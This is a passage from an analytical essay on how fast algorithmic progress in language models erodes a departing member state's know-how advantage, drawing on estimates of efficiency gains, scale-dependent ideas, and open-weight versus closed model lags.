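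One critic objected that the result depended on models like Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so that any competent rival could match them with far less. Scher reran the analysis without these models and got an average of 44x and a median of 16x, and the critic accepted that they didn't account for the result. The underlying worry is still reasonable. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, according to the available estimates. No new invention from that week explains the difference. The first model to reach a level often uses more compute than necessary, and a trend line that starts from such a model will overstate the rate of improvement.

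The critic also thought the method was unreliable because individual lines ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence, but said nearly all the lines were steeper than the 3x a year Scher had previously believed.

They disagreed more about what ought to count. Developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, which makes newer models look better than they are. Scher accepted this. The critic added that reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, so training compute no longer accounts for all the compute that matters. Scher answered that learning to reason is itself algorithmic progress, and that running a model on a dangerous task usually takes little compute. Scher's answer seems right for a government that would use a capability sparingly, but the critic's point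 matters more for one that wants to serve a whole civil service or run thousands of agents. By the end, the critic agreed that 3x a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

Scher and the critic also made forecasts. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the lowest training compute of any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth. That date has passed, but nobody appears to have published a check of either forecast. A fair check might be difficult because Artificial Analysis can change the tests in its index, which would change what a score of 65 means. The forecasts were also too cautious to settle much, since any fall between about 4x and 60x would have been inside both 80% intervals.

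### Evidence from prices and from a competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of using models, not the cost of training them. They collected the lowest available prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the amount of text each model read and wrote to complete a benchmark. This includes the extra cost of long reasoning, which a comparison of prices per word would miss. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

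Prices also fell because chips got cheaper and competition reduced profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic efficiency gain of about 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the figure for one set of graduate-level science questions at 3.2x, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x.

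As with training, the rate depends on the level of performance. Before these corrections, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models with the highest scores on the science questions, but only 1.7 for those with the lowest. For software engineering, the data were too sparse to rule out zero progress.

This study matters to a departing member that plans to download an open-weight model and run it cheaply. It is weak evidence of how quickly a training recipe goes out of date, even though it happens to give the same 3x figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure alongside Epoch AI's eight-month halving time and a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "maybe ~4x/year". The three figures agree closely, but Epoch AI's covers pre-training up to 2023, this study's covers running costs since 2024, and Amodei's is a guess. It still deserves some weight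 because he can see a leading company's unpublished results, which were not available for any of the other estimates.

The volunteers' contest to train small models quickly gives cleaner evidence, on a much smaller scale. Contestants must train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error, using the same text and eight H100 chips, and they publish the details of every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from these records that the compute needed has fallen by about 1.6x a year since 2019, or roughly 30-fold in total. Including the gains from better data and better use of data raises the total to around 300-fold, or 2.2x a year, but this addition is rough because it relies on second-hand information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

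Both figures are lower than the 2.5x a year that Karpathy's costs for GPT-2 implied, as expected, because cheaper chips also reduced those costs. The speedrun leaves out post-training and any method that only helps large models, so it probably understates a frontier developer's gains. But contestants can tune their code to this one task, and some of their tricks work only on small models, which inflates the figure.

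### What the 2026 estimates add

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) has the largest dataset, with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, the release date, the developer and the particular model. The release date captures methods that spread across the whole field. These methods reduced the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4x a year counting from the middle of each period.

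Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model that could reach a fairly low score, 15% after correcting for guesses. The compute used for the smallest such model fell 50-fold from January 2023 among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. If both declines lasted until March 2025, the rates are about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

So a single dataset can produce most of the range in the literature. The 3.4x figure is what developers in general gained from shared methods. The 60x figure comes from picking the most efficient model in the world each time, including any that owe their score to distillation, narrow tuning or luck. Neither a departing member nor the outsiders it competes with can count on matching the luckiest developer in the world.

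Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's February newsletter, is that efficiency improves 10x a year across all of training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is a judgement, and Ho admits that it might change from one day to the next. It is still helpful because Ho was lead author on two of the main studies, and the guess is more than three times the central figure of the earlier one.

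Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the most recent and one of the lowest, at about 2.5x a year with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the price study because the cost of running models matters most to whether automated AI research could sustain itself, which was the question behind the estimate. The other half was split equally among the 2024 estimate for language models, the older estimate for computer vision, and an experimental result of barely 1.1x a year that counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Three of these four sources cover nothing after 2023, so the low figure doesn't show that progress has slowed since Scher's analysis. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments might restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3x to 60x a year, and the newer work gives little reason to narrow it.

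### Why catching up is faster than leading

Progress at the frontier is harder to measure directly because that would require training a model at today's largest scale with methods from a few years ago. No company will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train an inferior model, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

Many people assume that a rate measured elsewhere applies at the frontier. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, estimates that "effective compute", the compute that older methods would have needed for the same result, grows about 10x a year. It multiplies 1.5x a year for better chips, 2.5x for higher spending and 3x for better algorithms, then rounds down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the usual model misspecified, because past gains have mostly favoured large-scale training.

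There is good reason to expect catching up to be quicker than advancing the frontier, because a follower has advantages that the leader lacks. It can distil from the leader's stronger model, and it knows that the goal is achievable. The leader may also have spent far more than necessary to reach that goal, which leaves the follower room to reach it for less.

Estimates of how much algorithms contribute at the frontier differ widely. For 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed 5% to 40% of the gains in performance to algorithms and the rest to more compute and data. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold between the first and last periods in their data, which could account for all of the improvement. But the top-scoring model in the last period was GPT-4.5, which was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Epoch AI's *AI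 software progress* lists an analysis of why GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4.5, used less training compute. GPT-5 is also well ahead of GPT-4.5 on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, so more training compute can't explain that improvement.

On the same scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better methods at fixed compute would have delivered about 0.3 units of that (range 0.1 to 0.5), so algorithms would account for roughly half of recent progress at the frontier. This estimate is probably more accurate than that of Mertens and colleagues for the period since reasoning models arrived, because their data stop in March 2025 and include few such models.

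### What an old recipe costs

The head-start formula also shows how many times as much training compute an old recipe needs as the latest one. The table leaves out the price study and Tadepalli's pooled figure because they mostly concern the cost of running models.

| Source | What the rate describes | Yearly rate | Range given | Recipe 6 months old | Recipe 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
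| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data and size | 1.6x | None | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x, later 1.5x to 64x | 1.7x | 3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field | 3.4x | None | 1.8x | 3.4x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x | 2.4x | 6x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most efficient models | 9x | 3x to 40x | 3x | 9x |
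| Epoch AI | All training, by judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x | 3.2x | 10x |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, by judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x | 4.5x | 20x |

The relevant rates for a departing state that wants to match a known capability are those for catch-up progress, which are probably around 10x to 20x a year. At 20x, a state that still uses its exit-day recipe a year later needs twenty times as much compute to match the same capability as a developer using the best current methods.

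These rates probably exaggerate how quickly the leaver's private knowledge loses its value. Part of the measured fall comes from distillation, and the leaver can distil from newer models as well as anyone else if their owners allow it, which they may not. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude, and a government that had left a joint project could expect its former partners to be at least as restrictive.

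If a leaver wants to compete at the frontier, its methods fall behind more slowly, perhaps by 3x to 6x a year, but the models it has to match keep improving. If the project's training runs keep growing at Epoch AI's figure of 5x a year and the leaver makes no improvements of its own, matching the project's best model a year after the exit would take 15 to 30 times the compute of the last run the leaver took part in. After six months it would take about four to five and a half times as much. The project's larger training runs account for more than half of the increase at 3x and a little under half at 6x, and the leaver would have to match them even if its methods were fully up to date.

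## Do a few lasting ideas account for most of the gains?

Whether a recipe that falls behind by 3x to 20x a year soon becomes worthless depends on where the gains come from. The same yearly rate could come from hundreds of small tricks, each replaced within a year or two, or from two or three ideas that stay in use for a decade. If a few ideas account for most of the gains, a researcher who went home in 2018 with a full understanding of the transformer would still know the most valuable part of today's recipes.

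*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that two ideas account for most of the 22,000-fold saving in training compute that Ho and colleagues had calculated for the years up to 2023. This conclusion depends on extrapolating a long way from very small models. Hans Gundlach also led the price study and wrote the analysis of the speedrun.

### Small tricks and two large ideas

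They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. In a small modern transformer, they swapped in older versions of several components: the activation function, the method of marking each word's position, the normalization that keeps numbers inside the network in a sensible range, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. Then they measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the swaps multiplied the compute needed by less than two, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

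The gains also overlapped. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one fragment at a time and keep a running memory of it. If the separate gains simply multiplied together, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was only 7.9. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into fragments brought the total to about 76x, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

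Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, with up to 29 million parameters for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. For each design they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, 1.9 is the part of it that no model could remove, C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α describes how quickly additional compute reduces the error. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage widens as training runs grow. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A transformer with four of its later refinements removed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version, which means that those refinements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

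The move to transformers is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning it saves more as training compute grows. The other such improvement in the study is the 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla after the model trained to test it, that developers should train smaller models on more data. An influential 2020 paper had advised spending most additional compute on making the model larger, but its experiments were too small to give the right answer. The 2022 work found that model and data should grow roughly in step. The old advice did little harm in small training runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it saves about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and roughly 18x at 10^24.

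They used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. At that size, their reconstruction is as follows.

| Change | Saving in training compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| All the scale-independent changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360x | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the savings multiply. If two changes each save 10x, they save 100x together, so it is natural to give each half the credit. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent ideas account for 88% of the gain. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the whole period's progress might amount to only 20x, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

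The total is very uncertain. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference gave 6,930x. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the current figure to between 485x and almost 36,000x, and a harsher version of the same check gives a far wider range. The final experiments took three days on eight old V100 chips. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers. The two ideas' large share of the gain is more robust than the total, since they made up most of the gain in every variation the team tried.

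### How one idea can look like steady progress

Suppose that developers invent a new method in year 0 and never improve it. At the size of their training runs that year, it saves 10x over the old method. Developers quadruple their compute every year, and each time they do, the saving grows by half.

| Year | Training compute, relative to year 0 | Saving over the old method | Saving over the year-0 method |
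|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 10x | 1x |
| 1 | 4x | 15x | 1x |
| 2 | 16x | 23x | 1x |
| 3 | 64x | 34x | 1x |
| 4 | 256x | 51x | 1x |
| 5 | 1,024x | 76x | 1x |

Efficiency appears to grow by 50% a year if we compare each year's largest model with the old method, but not if we compare it with the year-0 method. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example. If developers keep training ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts saves a constant 2x.

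A member that left in year 0 with the new method would still be fully up to date in year 5. It would need to increase its compute as fast as everyone else but wouldn't have to learn anything new. To the extent that measured progress comes from old scale-dependent ideas, the leaver can keep up by buying chips, and its know-how goes out of date more slowly than the yearly rates suggest.

This argument applies to estimates that combine models of many sizes, such as Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year, but it doesn't explain fast catch-up progress. Catch-up studies track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and a scale-dependent idea lowers that compute only once, when developers adopt it. The 10x to 20x a year that these studies suggest must have other causes, such as better data, distillation and new kinds of training.

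A commenter on a later essay about the paper doubted that it explains even the 3x. The dataset of Ho and colleagues contains large and small models from many years, the commenter argued, so their analysis should have found no progress if later models had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. This is right in principle, but compute and date rise together so closely in the data that their effects are hard to separate, as the commenter accepted.

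### Ho's response, and the case for data

Anson Ho replied in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter and accepted most of the criticism of his own earlier work. He now thinks that scaling up a handful of ideas probably produced much of the measured progress, and that nearly all the existing estimates, including his, were misleading about its causes. But he still thought the question was open. The LSTM experiments had used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the version of the paper he read extrapolated from them to 10^23. It also explained progress of only 2.2x a year, compared with his own guess of 10x. And models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to scale-dependent ideas.

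Ho relies on Beren Millidge for the view that better data explains much of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argued that developers had moved from raw web pages to carefully processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks they cared about. AI developers also spend heavily on data; Surge AI, which sells it to them, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Millidge added that changes to architectures and optimizers had started to matter more again in 2025, after several years in which developers had mostly scaled up.

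Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. They trained models on every combination of recipe and collection, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on a set of fairly easy question-answering tests. Over the six years, better data saved 12x and better recipes saved 3.7x. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from one without the other.

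This fits the Origin paper because Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest single gain. The remaining gain is 3.7x from six years of public work on optimizers, normalization and other improvements, or about 1.24x a year. A member that had left with a good transformer recipe in 2019 and ignored every later improvement of this kind would have lost far less than the headline rates imply, at least when training small models.

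The result might be different at the frontier. Careful filtering helps a small model because it has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that efficiency is the wrong measure for much of the work on recipes, because its main benefit was to let developers use far more compute without the training run collapsing or the chips running out of memory. An experiment with 10^19 FLOP is too small to measure that benefit.

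### Which know-how lasts

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Steve Byrnes, sorts the field's know-how into five categories. Byrnes describes himself as "not remotely an expert" on the subject and has never trained a language model, though Gundlach and others commented on drafts. The categories are useful for a departing member because some kinds of knowledge depend on particular hardware much more than others. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the essay, which doesn't discuss durability in this sense.

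| Category | Examples | After a change of chips | Use value over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | The transformer, Chinchilla rebalancing, optimizers | Mostly survives | Years, often more than a decade for the best |
| Long-context methods | Compact ways of storing what the model has read | The ideas survive; some settings need changing | Probably years |
| Optimizations for one setup | Tuned chip code, number formats, ways of dividing work among chips | Mostly lost | As long as the chips stay in use |
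| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, filters | Survives | Mixed: methods last, but particular datasets age |
| Changes that are hard to express as efficiency | RLHF, reasoning training, use of images and tools | Survives | Years |

Byrnes thinks core learning methods, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. An earlier version of the essay put the figure at 3x to 5x. Byrnes raised it after a commenter listed more than a dozen newer techniques that the Origin paper hadn't tested, many of them from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Gundlach replied that the paper covered only innovations up to mid-2023 and agreed that several of the later ones were important.

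Long-context methods let a model work with long documents. An ordinary transformer stores information about every fragment it has read, which soon fills the chip's memory. A 2019 method cut the storage drastically but made the model somewhat worse, and later methods recovered most of the lost quality. Byrnes couldn't find a good estimate of what long-context methods are worth. They would probably still be useful on different chips, because memory is scarce on all of them, but they would be less valuable on a chip with much more memory.

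Optimizations lose the most value when the hardware changes, as the repeated rewriting of FlashAttention showed. Their gains are also limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that tuning can make a careless first version up to 20 times as fast, and that after many months of work perhaps another 3x remains. Much of this effort only stops performance from falling as clusters grow. Published training runs used 46% of their chips' theoretical capacity in 2022 and about 39% in 2025, according to the commenter who listed the newer techniques. By Byrnes's guess, a departing member's first attempts on a different make of chip could be many times slower than what its engineers were used to.

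Know-how about data doesn't depend on the chip, but the departing member state has to pay for new datasets before it can use that know-how. Some of what its staff remember may also mislead them later, if a data filter that helped a small model holds back a large one.

The last category contains some of the most important recent advances. A critic of the essay argued that they should count as efficiency gains, since a small model trained to reason can match a much larger one that wasn't. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training was worth about a 10x increase in pre-training compute, though the resulting models cost more to run. Whether or not these advances count as efficiency gains, the knowledge applies to almost any model on almost any chip.

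Even core methods depend partly on hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the transformer scales well partly because it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. A radically different kind of computer might favour another design, but chips from a different company wouldn't.

### What "secret sauce" means

The ideas discussed so far are public. A departing member's secrets would be whatever the project knows beyond them, and the best statistical evidence on such private advantages comes from Mertens and colleagues. Their equation for the 809 models is

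log-odds of a correct answer = constant + β log C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are a rescaled version of the MMLU-Pro score, C is training compute and β was 0.79. The developer effect measures how much better or worse a developer's models score than expected from their compute and release date. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, the developer for 14%, and features of the individual model for 47%.

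Compute mattered much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues found that it accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the leader in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the leader in their last. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without superior access to compute. A member that left with excellent knowledge but few chips would therefore be unlikely to build the best model in the world.

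Know-how may be worth more than the remaining 10% to 20%, because the equation attributes scale-dependent improvements to compute. Nearly every model in the data is a transformer, so the transformer's advantage is included in β, the return on compute. A developer without the transformer would have had a much lower return. The same is true of the techniques needed to use an enormous cluster. The study compares developers that all had the most important ideas, so it can't show what those ideas are worth.

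Below the frontier, the developer effects were large. Dividing an effect by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. On this measure, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. If secret methods explained those figures, a departing engineer could take a very large advantage home.

But a developer effect includes anything that consistently distinguishes one company's models from another's. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill alongside special techniques. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from synthetic text, and the compute count leaves out the larger models that wrote it. Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to reach the low score in Mertens and colleagues' efficiency comparison. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and distilling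 from the original, and published the method. Both companies benefited partly from owning or having access to a stronger model, which a departing member would lose when its accounts were closed.

A company can also get a high score by training its models for the kind of question in the test, which would look the same in the data. The estimates are also too imprecise to be much help for the companies most likely to have valuable secrets. The coefficients imply factors of roughly 10x for OpenAI, 9x for Anthropic and 13x for xAI, but the margins of error are so wide that none of the three differs significantly from the small developers. Their compute figures are outside estimates, because the companies don't publish them.

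Models from the same company varied widely too. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this must be specialization or luck, so a departing member that knew all of a company's usual methods still couldn't be sure of matching its best model. Some of it may also be new know-how. A developer effect is an average over the whole period, so if a company discovered something important in 2024, part of the benefit would show up as unusually efficient individual models. This method is probably least able to detect the secrets that a project would most want to protect.

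### The next idea, while it is still secret

Lasting ideas provide a weaker argument for compartments than their importance suggests. The transformer, the Chinchilla correction, mixture-of-experts and RLHF are all public, so they are useful but give no one an exclusive advantage. The appendix of valuable insights in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cites public research for every category. This is unavoidable in a public report, so the appendix is little evidence of what companies are hiding now.

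The case for protection is strongest when outsiders don't yet have an idea of the same importance. In the head-start model, a leaver's advantage shrinks from the day it leaves, but the advantage could grow if the secret is more useful at larger scale. If the method in the numerical example were secret, a member that left with it in year 0 and kept increasing its compute would be 10 times as efficient as outsiders at first and 34 times as efficient three years later. The advantage would disappear all at once when outsiders found the idea, but not before.

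Outsiders might not take long to find such ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that they get easier to find as compute grows. With today's budgets, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers who had missed the idea would notice it on the first serious attempt. Forethought also cites two studies suggesting that mixture-of-experts is scale-dependent and saves 7x to 20x in large runs, well above the 2x in the Origin paper. If that is right, growing compute has made the benefits of mixture-of-experts much harder to miss.

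However, outsiders with small budgets may not notice the idea, because it looks unremarkable in the experiments they can afford. Many promising changes also fail when developers scale them up. A departing researcher knows from expensive tests which of a hundred plausible ideas still worked in a large run. That knowledge could save a state with a moderate budget years of failed experiments, although the state would still need a lot of compute to benefit fully from the ideas that worked.

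RAND's RLHF example shows how much the value of an idea depends on timing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary that had the method before its publication in June 2017. That adversary would first have had to realise that the method would be useful for language, since the original experiments used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. It would also have had to wait for larger models, since, as Ho points out in the Epoch AI newsletter, RLHF would probably have been wasted on language models as small as GPT-2. The adversary would have gained an exclusive advantage only if the method had stayed secret for the several years it took models to become large enough. A departing member in the same position might not have known that it was leaving with something extremely valuable.

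A project won't always have a secret like this to protect. Gundlach and colleagues identified two scale-dependent ideas in about eleven years. If one project had discovered both and kept each secret for a year, it would have held such a secret about 18% of the time. Counting mixture-of-experts and RLHF as well would double that share. These figures are rough because they are based on a handful of events. But a member that can choose when to leave would try to do so while the project had such a secret.

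Even then, compartments might not hide an idea like the Chinchilla correction. A team that trains a model has to know how large the model is and how much text it will be trained on, and anyone could have worked out most of the correction from those two numbers. A new data filter or method of reasoning training is easier to keep within one team, because the engineers who run the cluster can do their jobs without knowing how it works.

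## How soon do outsiders learn the same things anyway?

A departing member keeps its advantage over outsiders only until they learn what it knows. Nobody can directly observe how long this takes (the public lag), because companies don't announce when they make a discovery or copy a rival's. Researchers instead measure how long open-weight models take to match closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Their estimates range from a little over one month to about ten months.

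### The gap between open-weight and closed models

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to match the scores closed models had reached on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single capability number for each model from its scores on many benchmarks. Since January 2023, open models had taken 3.5 months on average to catch up (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3). An open model counted as having caught up if its score wasn't significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, counted as a match for GPT-4, with 126, about 14 months after GPT-4 came out.

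In May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method and estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. When the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average gap grew to six months. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the method changed and four months is well within the interval around the earlier estimate.

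The most recent figures, from December, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, it counts the days from when a closed model first matched or beat its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open model's weights became public. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind on 1 December. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because a month had passed without a better open model. Launch-day figures therefore measure the lag when it is smallest, a problem that Epoch AI's daily average avoids.

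Estimates of the lag also depend on whether they allow for measurement error. Epoch AI, which did, treated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model of its time. Raschka, who did not and who used a different index, put it 71 days behind.

The choice of test can matter more than either. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI estimate. The first index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 was strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months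 from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Public benchmarks make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. A separate analysis in 2026 covered 17 benchmarks, of which eight kept their questions at least partly private. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model first crossed each one an open model did the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The most recent gaps were roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This is probably because open developers tune their models harder to public tests or do less to keep test questions out of their training data. But the private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers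 often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can be slightly worse than the original.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyberattack skills on 70 short tasks and some long simulated attacks, then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a gap of four months on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 6 to 7 months quoted earlier comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, which compared a newer open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models on a cyber version of the ECI. A test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's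 *Open-weight models*, also gave a gap of about seven months.

| Measurement | What it compares | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
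| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

All these measurements estimate how long ago closed models were as good as today's open models. A project that has just lost a member needs a forecast of how long outsiders will take to match what it can do now. The two figures are the same only if the lag is constant. In July, scaling01 extrapolated the trends of the two leading Chinese developers and estimated that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its April announcement, several months longer than the measured gap.

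Outsiders were quicker in at least one field, cyberattacks, where restricting access to a model didn't keep its capability scarce for long. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind.

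### Why a capability gap is not a knowledge gap

Open developers have much less compute than their closed rivals, so they would be behind even if they knew the same things. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter by Anson Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units, and the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. A developer with exactly the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the training compute would therefore be roughly eight months behind. The 0.39 figure is an average of three model families. Using Llama 2 alone gives a lag of eleven months, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives five.

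That is longer than most of the measured gaps. If compute were the only complication, open developers would have to know more than the closed companies, which is hard to believe. The data behind Epoch AI's May estimate include an example. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with roughly 6.6 × 10^25, though that figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, with about an eleventh of the compute. Moonshot's methods may have been better than those OpenAI used the previous summer, but they probably weren't eleven times better.

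Distillation is an obvious part of the explanation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into a set of smaller models. R1 solved 80% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73% and the one with 1.5 billion solved 29%.

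Ho tentatively concludes in the Epoch AI newsletter that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by far more for a narrow range. He doubts that the reduction can reach tenfold across a broad range. Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and a developer that wants strong reasoning still has to train its model through large-scale practice on tasks. The owner of the stronger model can also refuse to sell access.

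A developer that distils another developer's model gets some of its abilities without learning how that developer produced them. In a footnote to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that the gap between models therefore understates how far behind open developers' algorithms are. Outsiders may still lack a departing member's know-how after they have matched its models, and the know-how would then help the member build the next generation. But if the member left the project to get one particular capability, it loses its advantage as soon as outsiders can get that capability by distillation.

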